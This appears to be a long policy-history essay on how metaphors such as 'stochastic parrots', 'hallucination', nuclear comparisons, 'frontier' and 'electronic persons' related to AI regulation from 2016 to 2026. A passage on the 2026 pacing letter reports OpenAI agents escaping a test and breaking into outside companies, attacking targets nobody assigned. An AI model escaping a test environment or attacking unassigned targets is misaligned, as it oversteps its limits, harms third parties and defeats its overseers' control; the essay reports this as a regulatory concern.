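Official attention to language models rose sharply in 2023, two years after "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was published and a few months after ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT's release explains the timing far better than the metaphor does, so evidence of any influence the metaphor had must come from what officials wrote.

The closest resemblance is in advice from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices. In February 2023 one of its lawyers, Michael Atleson, warned companies in *Keep your AI claims in check* not to exaggerate what their products could do. In *The Luring Test*, posted on 1 May, he warned that people may trust a chatbot more when it uses personal pronouns and emojis, and may come to think it understands them and is on their side. Bender and colleagues had described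 the same mistake. Atleson also said it was perhaps a bad time to dismiss AI ethics staff. The remark may have reminded some readers of Gebru, although Microsoft had cut an ethics team only weeks earlier.

These posts created no new duties, because Congress had already banned deceptive business practices in 1938. The test is whether a practice is likely to mislead customers, so a company that presents a chatbot as a trustworthy adviser can break this law regardless of how much the chatbot understands. The FTC's lawyers could have given the same advice based on their own statute and decades of research on why people trust machines.

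At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman told senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". The remark resembles Bender's warning against imagining a mind in the machine, but it also suited Altman's company, because people usually blame the user when a tool does harm. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long criticised claims that language models understand, compared the models to bulls in a china shop and asked for safety reviews like those for new medicines. His low opinion of the models' understanding did not lead him to want weaker regulation, though the word "just" in "just autocomplete" might suggest that it would.

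In August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance, including both bias and the existential threat that critics had dismissed as science fiction.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to record energy consumption and publish a summary of their training data, much as Bender and colleagues had recommended in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). The paper may not be the source of the training data rule, because copyright holders also wanted to know what was in the data. Gebru and Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, had already proposed standard documentation for datasets and models in 2018. If their work influenced the Act's drafters, it was more likely through those earlier proposals. The Act's duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine appeared in the European Commission's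 proposal of April 2021, weeks after the paper, which left little time for the paper to influence it. California had passed a narrower law on undisclosed bots in 2018.

These examples therefore offer little evidence that the metaphor shaped regulation. Officials shared several of the paper's concerns, but nobody gave the parrot or autocomplete as a reason for a rule, and each duty has an older or more direct explanation. The metaphor may have helped critics to be heard when officials were deciding which risks to list. To find out, a historian would need to compare drafts and submissions from before and after 2021.

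### Hallucination or confabulation

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of twelve risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. One risk is that these systems confidently state falsehoods, which NIST called "confabulation" rather than the more popular "hallucination". According to a footnote, some people who commented on the draft thought "hallucination" and "fabrication" made the systems sound human, which is itself a risk.

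LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni make a similar objection in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026). A hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. When it cites a book that does not exist, it is producing text that is likely given its training. They argue that terms like "hallucination" allow "glosslighting", in which companies benefit from the human-sounding meaning and retreat to a narrow technical one when challenged.

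"Confabulation" has the same problem, however, because it is also a psychological term, for false memories that people produce without meaning to lie. Hinton prefers it for that reason, since he wants to show that models and people remember in the same way. His example, in Buntz's account, is John Dean, who testified about Watergate without knowing that tapes existed and sincerely described meetings that had never happened. NIST chose the word for the opposite purpose, to make the systems sound less human. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* records a more unusual proposal, to say that a model "multiverses" when it invents facts.

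The change of word seems to have had no effect on what anyone must do. The NIST profile is voluntary, and its advice to check a model's sources and citations would be just as sensible if the problem had a different name. Judges were also able to act without the new term. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had broken a decades-old rule that requires lawyers to check what they submit.

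NIST's explanation of confabulation may have more practical value than its choice of that word. The profile describes confabulation as a natural result of designing a model to predict the next word. Someone suing over a false answer could quote that passage to show that the developer should have foreseen the error. This would address Novelli and colleagues' objection that "hallucination" hides the role of design, and it would work equally well if the profile had kept that term.

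The same document says that training a single language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York. That is roughly equal to Strubell's figure of 284 tonnes, so the document probably repeats the estimate that Google's researchers had challenged in 2021. If so, a figure from the debate over the parrot paper was taken up more in official guidance than the parrot metaphor was.

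### What the new proofs settle

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

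The proof refutes the inference that a text predictor cannot do new reasoning. The models cannot have copied it, because nobody had written one. Readers cannot have supplied the coherence themselves either, as Bender and colleagues thought they did with ordinary text, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap, however fluent the prose.

AI's recent results in mathematics are hard to explain as lucky finds from repeated attempts. By July 2026 an AI model had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The results are also too numerous to be flukes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis from December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during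 a wave of AI results.

Another reply is that these systems are no longer plain text predictors, because after the first stage of training, developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. This is true and also weakens Hinton's argument, since prediction alone may not have produced the reasoning. But ChatGPT already had further training after the prediction stage when it launched, and critics still called it autocomplete, so they cannot now limit the word to models trained only on prediction, which nobody sells.

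The claim that language models do not understand meaning still stands. Formal mathematics is the subject in which a reasoner can get furthest by manipulating symbols according to rules, so a proof in Lean does not show that a model knows what a wave or a needle is. The proofs do weaken the claim that models do not plan, since writing a long proof requires choosing intermediate steps to reach a distant goal. They do not show that any system wants control, but "it only predicts the next word" is no longer a reason not to check whether one does.

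The other warnings of 2021 did not depend on models being bad at reasoning. A system that can prove theorems may still have learned from undocumented data, and it may still treat some groups unfairly. Proofs are also unusually easy to verify. If a chatbot clearly and confidently tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, no proof checker like Lean will catch the error, and the patient may not know who is responsible for it.

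## Comparisons with nuclear weapons and pandemics, 2023 to 2026

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" compared language models to parrots and warned that people would trust them too much, a concern that suggests warning labels. In 2023 another group, which included the heads of several companies that build the models, compared AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics. The nuclear comparison suggests licences, inspections and controls on raw materials. By mid-May of that year, the head of OpenAI was asking the US Senate for similar measures.

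### From the pause letter to Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a charity concerned with extreme risks, asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm and tracking of "large pools of computational capability". The institute dates the letter 22 March, but it made news a week later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

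The letter's examples of technologies that society had paused were human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen, sometimes making it more infectious, to study it. It did not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison came two days later, when Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, presented the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition as still relevant. In these 1945 documents, scientists from the atomic bomb project urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

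On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House (2023) listed AI's risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and did not mention extinction.

At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press or "more like the atom bomb", according to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). After Gary Marcus compared AI to a bull in a china shop, Richard Blumenthal, the chair, called it a bomb in a china shop. Sam Altman proposed licences and tests for models above a threshold of capability. As a precedent for global rules, he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Four senators supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law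 firm Pillsbury.

Yet the idea that AI could cause human extinction was still unfamiliar enough that people could misread it. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of its effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a "global priority", along with work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The statement compares priorities and does not say that AI works like a bomb or a virus. In the press release,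 Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further and said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. He also used COVID-19 to argue for building institutions before a disaster.

| Date in 2023 | Official step | Before or after the statement of 30 May |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | Before |
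| 4 May | White House meeting with four chief executives | Before |
| 16 May | Senate hearing with Altman | Before |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Before |
| 7 June | Britain announces an AI safety summit | After |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | After |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | After |
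| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | After |

The statement therefore cannot explain why governments took up the subject. Hawley gave a better reason at the hearing when he said that a year earlier the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Even the phrase "existential threats" had appeared in the British government's account of Sunak's meeting six days before the statement came out.

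The statement affected what leaders said afterwards. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech a week before Bletchley. But leaders differed on how to respond. In June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, while von der Leyen proposed a panel like the one that assesses climate science. In Washington the older concerns continued alongside the new one. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) describes Harris discussing discrimination and other harms with civil rights, labour and consumer leaders in July.

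Morris (2026), in *VET*, writes that some signatories may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines implied that experts thought extinction might be near. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble said the aim was to "open up discussion".

### What carries over from nuclear control

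Nuclear control consists of at least three separate systems. National regulators license reactors, IAEA inspectors check countries' records of their nuclear material, and supplier countries restrict exports of sensitive equipment. Altman's proposals drew on all three, since he wanted to require licences, create an international body and use America's hold over the chip supply.

The nuclear comparison is strongest for chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced processors, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count these processors. Altman told the senators that this scarcity made international standards workable, even though the idea sounded impractical. The United States had already restricted China's access to such chips in October 2022. Those restrictions, the policy that most resembles nuclear control,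 came before the nuclear comparisons of 2023 and grew out of rivalry with China.

The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens after training. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which, unlike plutonium, can be copied at almost no cost. Once someone steals the weights or the developer releases them, inspecting the data centre that produced them achieves little, so controls have to work before or during training, or keep the file secure.

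Civilian use also complicates the comparison with nuclear weapons. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. No similar measurement separates a model that helps chemists find medicines from one that helps somebody design a poison, because the same model may do both.

At the hearing, Senator Richard Durbin said that the American government had been involved in nuclear technology "from day one", whereas private companies had developed AI. He added that an American agency would have no authority over developers abroad. Altman again pointed to the chip supply in response.

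The IAEA is also a flawed model because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspections voluntarily, at sites they choose. Two of them, the United States and China, also lead in AI, so a faithful copy of the system would largely exempt the two countries where inspection matters most.

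The pandemic comparison better fits the way AI systems can be copied, since pathogens also multiply and cross borders. It suggests laboratory safety rules, early warning and a society that can withstand an outbreak. The pause letter's example of gain-of-function research is closer still, because it is risky work done in a few laboratories. The American government suspended its funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017, but it could not restrain AI companies that raise their money from investors in the same way.

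### Counting operations

Biden's order set a reporting threshold that looks very much like a limit on nuclear material. Developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications) had to tell the government, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. That provision treated pandemics as a direct risk of AI rather than a comparison, because officials feared that a model might help someone start one.

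A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Reaching the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 29,000 such chips running for 100 days. The order also covered large computing clusters, defined partly by a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster could in principle reach the threshold in about twelve days.

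The IAEA similarly treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Under both rules, the amount alone triggers the duty, so officials do not have to guess anyone's intentions.

But eight kilograms of plutonium stay equally dangerous over time, while the number of computing operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled the best American models in January 2025, was built on a model trained with only about a thirtieth of the threshold number of operations. Training also leaves no material to weigh, so an inspector who arrives afterwards has to rely on the developer's records, and the same chips may already be running something else.

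The order also imposed much milder duties than the nuclear comparison suggests. It created no licence, inspectorate or upper limit on training. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. This law could support a demand for reports, but a general licensing system would probably have needed a new act of Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed such an act in September 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

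The word "threshold" had come up in May, when Altman proposed one based on capability. Officials may have chosen computing power because it was the only quantity a developer could estimate before training. Computing power would have had that advantage without any comparison to uranium. The European Union later adopted a lower computing threshold in its AI Act.

### The word "frontier"

The Bletchley summit adopted a less dramatic metaphor, the "frontier". Its declaration concerned "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could be equally harmful. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed it. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but created no binding duties.

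Neither the pause letter nor the statement used the word "frontier", and in May the White House had described the companies as "at the forefront". In September, British officials renamed April's Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Between April and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. They and a group of policy researchers were using "frontier" for a class of models before the taskforce was renamed. The word's more general use for scientific research dates back at least to 1945, when Vannevar Bush called his case for public funding of research *Science, the Endless Frontier*.

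A frontier is the edge of settled land, so the metaphor presents AI companies as explorers and places the danger in territory nobody has reached. This makes advance testing look sensible but gives less prominence to harms from systems already in wide use, such as biased hiring software or false medical advice. The metaphor also implies that the land is empty and that someone will inevitably cross it.

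The "frontier" metaphor creates a problem for legislators because the frontier moves as models improve. Suppose the best model of 2026 can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two years later, a cheaper model may have the same ability and no longer count as frontier AI, though it is just as dangerous and more people have it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 avoided part of this problem by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which had ceased to be in force eight months earlier.

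### Who benefits

Critics soon argued that these comparisons suited large companies. Making Science Public's *Hunting for AI metaphors* quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman as saying that the nuclear analogy "heavily misleads policy-makers". She argued that rules based on it would protect technology companies from competition without stopping people from building powerful AI. A company with thousands of lawyers can get a licence more easily than a university laboratory. Developers who let anyone download their weights would have the most difficulty getting one, since they cannot control how the weights are used afterwards.

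The list of signatories partly supports this suspicion. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, while leaders of Meta, which gave its models away, did not. Elon Musk signed the pause letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company. But Hinton had just left Google, Bengio was a professor, and other signatories of the extinction statement specialized in pandemics, climate change or nuclear technology, so commercial interest cannot explain their signatures.

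The companies mainly replied that the rules should apply only to the most powerful models. On 22 May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed exempting smaller companies and open-source projects from licences and audits. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was consistent with this. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, so the main reporting rule probably covered no existing model and no newcomer. A report also costs little compared with a training run of that size. But Biderman was objecting to stricter rules, which the United States never adopted, so her prediction remains untested.

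The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged past accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the regulated companies. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading laboratory, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. But he also said that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone tends to preserve the leader's position, even if the leader's fears are sincere.

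### A change of names

Official language changed quickly in 2025. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January, the 10^26 reporting requirement lost its basis. According to outside estimates, the first models to exceed that threshold appeared only in February. That same month, Britain's AI Safety Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Security Institute. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. The summit series, which began at Bletchley as a "safety" summit, continued with an "Action" summit in Paris in 2025 and an "Impact" summit in New Delhi in 2026.

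The British change kept the weapons frame of 2023 but dropped concerns closer to those of the parrot paper. The government said the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or free speech.

Campaigners kept using much the same language. In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute published a letter that listed "ungoverned AI" alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and 2,672 people signed it. Its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has more than 134,000 signatures. American federal policy moved in the opposite direction throughout 2025, so the language alone was evidently not enough to keep the government's attention.

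### Why slowing down returned in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures at first, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The 2023 letter had demanded an immediate halt, but Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the 2026 signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary.

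Several disclosures came first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists three:

- On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June it said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause.
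- On 21 July OpenAI reported that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into outside companies.

The third disclosure came a week before the letter. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its own training.

Amodei gave a similar explanation for his change of mind. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He was persuaded by September 2026 because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack.

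New capabilities and incidents explain the timing much better than new language does. The main comparisons had been available for three years, and federal officials paid them little attention for two of those years. This explanation calls for some caution because the companies decide what to disclose and when, and some of them wanted regulation. But a break-in at another company is harder to dismiss as publicity than a warning about the future is.

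Calling for a "pace" rather than a "pause" probably affected who signed the frontier lab employees' open letter, since a runner can set a pace without stopping. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. The company's supporting statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, said the world would need to slow AI progress only "at some point in the future", which a company could endorse without changing its immediate plans.

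The nuclear comparison also changed. In 2023 people mostly compared AI with the bomb and asked for inspectors. In 2026 Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, compared AI that rapidly improves itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". A chain reaction is dangerous because of its speed, and reactor operators slow it with control rods. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, illustrated Amodei's November proposals with a picture of him lowering control rods into a loop of AI building AI. Altman had used the Manhattan Project in 2017 to ask for public money, but Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, used it to warn that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

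In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Parekh reports that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He also rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

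Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that he was willing to accept some loss, but it doesn't answer Karpf's question about who should set the pace.

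The White House responded with a much lighter measure, a one-page accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. The administration also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is one of the few measures of 2026 with an obvious nuclear precedent, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline with China would help the two governments respond to an accident but would not limit what either country may build.

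## From electronic person to regulated product in European Union law, 2016 to 2026

The European Union adopted the first comprehensive AI law in 2024, after its institutions had changed their view of what they were regulating. In 2016, members of the European Parliament were discussing whether robots might become legal persons. By 2021, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, was treating AI as a product, like a lift or a toy. The final law also applied an idea from banking supervision to models that can do many different things.

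### Robots as electronic persons

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots in 2015, before the phrase "electronic persons" was in the news (European Parliament, *European civil law rules in robotics*). The committee's rapporteur, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, presented the Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* in May 2016. The full Parliament adopted a revised version in February 2017.

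The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek to show that people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". It then cites a more ordinary reason for acting, a 29 per cent rise in robot sales in 2014.

It addressed a real problem in liability law. A care robot might learn from experience how fast to lift patients, then lift an old man too fast and break his hip. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a patient in that position had to prove the damage, a defect and the link between them. The manufacturer could reply that the robot was in good order when it left the factory and only later learned to lift too fast. A negligence claim would require a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided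 the accident, and the nursing home would say that nobody could. The Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would not be enough once robots made autonomous decisions.

The Parliament asked the Commission to study six possible solutions. Most concerned money: compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund, and a choice between one general fund and separate funds for each category of robot. A registration number would link each robot to its fund. The sixth would give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A company is already a legal person in this sense, since it can own property and be sued. Delvaux's draft had given electronic persons rights as well as obligations, but the adopted text mentioned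 only the duty to pay. The Parliament also said that for now responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

The proposal for "electronic persons" was one sub-clause in a resolution of 68 paragraphs, but it got most of the attention. After the committee's vote, The Independent ran the headline *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’*. *Tool or Colleague?*, a later essay against AI personhood, observes that the phrase caused alarm even though its purpose was to assign liability.

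Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, organised the opposition. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018), she told colleagues that the Commission was drafting its AI strategy and might include legal personality for robots. More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed her letter by April 2018 (Euronews, 2018), and it had 257 signatures by June.

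The signatories rejected the claim that people could not be held liable for self-learning machines. Their technical argument, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, was that this belief came from overvaluing even the most advanced robots and from "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction". Their legal argument was that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Giving robots the legal status of humans would give them human rights, including a right to dignity, while robots with the status of companies would need human beings to represent and direct them.

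One signatory gave further reasons in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), after a seminar at Utrecht University. The Parliament had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control. Even the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, might be "taking decisions" under that definition. Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning, who spoke at the seminar, pointed out that people could still trace the human involvement in what robots did.

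The complaint about science fiction was fair, since the text begins with Frankenstein's monster. The argument about human rights was weaker, because a company can be sued without having a right to dignity, and legislators could have given robots an equally limited status. A better objection is that a robot owns only what somebody puts in its fund. If the fund runs out, the victim gets no compensation, and the manufacturer avoids liability because the legally responsible "person" is the robot it built and sold.

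The Commission's strategy of April 2018 did not propose electronic persons. In 2019 an expert group told the Commission that they were unnecessary, and in October 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Some American states later wrote similar positions into law. Nevejans's letter probably helped defeat the idea, but there were other obstacles. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, and at the Utrecht seminar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the Union had the power to create a new kind of person. The Commission also did not take up the compulsory insurance or the compensation funds, though neither had provoked a comparable campaign.

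### A product with a purpose

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, modelled on the laws that govern the safety of machinery, lifts and toys. Software for sorting job applications shows how this works:

1. The company that puts the software on the market is the "provider", the counterpart of a manufacturer. It states the software's intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.
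2. The purpose determines the risk class. This software is high-risk because recruitment appears in a list of sensitive uses, Annex III, along with exam scoring and credit scoring.
3. A high-risk system must meet set requirements. The provider has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and achieve adequate accuracy and security.
4. Before selling the software, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, providers do this themselves.
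5. Standards bodies translate the requirements into technical detail. The law presumes that a provider who follows the official standards has complied.
6. The provider applies the CE mark, familiar from toys and kettles, and monitors the software in use. A substantial change means a new assessment.

AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that already needs an outside check under the laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, including social scoring. Systems such as chatbots mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and most other AI faces no new duties.

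"Product" is hardly a metaphor for software that a company sells, but the word implies that someone finished the software before selling it and knows what it is for. It also suggests that engineers can test whether it is safe. A laboratory can test a lift cable by pulling it until it snaps, but there is no equivalent test for whether hiring software is fair to women.

The Commission had reasons to regulate AI as a product regardless of how people pictured it. The Union's treaties let it harmonise rules for the single market, and product safety law is one of the main ways it uses that power. The Union also already had the statutes, testing bodies and inspectors. The Commission would probably have chosen product law even if everyone had called AI an electronic brain.

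The older metaphor of intelligence survived mainly in the definition of AI. The briefing on metaphors that the European Parliament published in 2021 praised the proposal for defining AI by its techniques, such as machine learning and statistics, rather than by apparent intelligence. It added that only the power of the word "AI" could explain why one law covered such different tools. But the list of techniques risked including ordinary software, so the member states' negotiators returned to words for mental activity. A progress report from that November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), describes their narrower definition, under which a system had to work out how to achieve human-set objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling".

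### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

The same language model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, so its developer has no single purpose to declare, and the process fails at the second step. The Council, which represents the member states, noticed this problem well before ChatGPT existed.

| Date | Text or event | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
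| 29 November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council | No duties unless someone gives the system a purpose |
| 13 May 2022 | Draft by France, the next chair | Some duties for systems that others may put to high-risk uses |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Duties, with the Commission to settle the details later |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for developers of all "foundation models" |
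| 28 November 2023 | Draft by Spain, then chairing the Council | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, more for those with systemic risk |
| 13 June 2024 | Final Act | Two levels of duties, with a lower threshold for the upper one |

General-purpose AI entered the draft AI Act a year and a day before ChatGPT's launch. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the presidency's explanation that systems for tasks such as translation and question answering "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one should not trigger any duties. A company that gave such a system a purpose would become its provider.

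The drafters gave their view of the technology as the reason for the exemption, which is unusually good evidence that this view affected the legal text. They reasoned that regulated products have purposes, so a system without a purpose was exempt. The exemption also suited the companies that sold such systems, so the reasoning may have been convenient as well as sincere.

The exemption for general-purpose AI lasted less than six months. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that France wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Member states discussed the proposal on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, and were still revising the rules in September under the Czech presidency. The French draft also treated AI as a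 product, but with the general-purpose system as a component. A small firm that builds hiring software on another company's model needs that company's help to document how the model was trained, much as a carmaker needs information from its brake supplier. Treating AI as a product could thus support either exempting the developer of the general-purpose system or regulating it.

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for systems like ChatGPT, so Boine's second case study is right that the launch in November 2022 caught legislators unprepared. But it wrongly says that the Parliament, Council and Commission were already negotiating the final text. They could not have been, because the Council settled its position six days after the launch and the Parliament took another six months (Council of the EU, 2024).

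ChatGPT still changed the result a great deal. Before its release, the Council was discussing how responsibility should pass between suppliers. Afterwards, the Parliament wrote requirements for the models themselves, whether or not they were built into a product. Its committees agreed on these in May 2023, before the statement on extinction risk was published, so the statement did not prompt them.

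### A word from banking

The AI Act places extra duties on the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". In finance, the term means the danger that trouble at one institution will spread to the rest, as it did after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The term had already entered technology law through the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services. The AI Act's drafters may have taken it from that law rather than directly from finance.

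Part of the comparison works well. Thousands of applications may rely on one model, so a flaw in the model can appear in all of them at once, just as a bad mortgage security can damage every bank that holds it. The final definition covers harm that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The Spanish draft, which the Council of the EU (2023) circulated on 28 November, lacked this wording and referred to serious harm to the economy, society, national security and public health, which any large disaster could cause.

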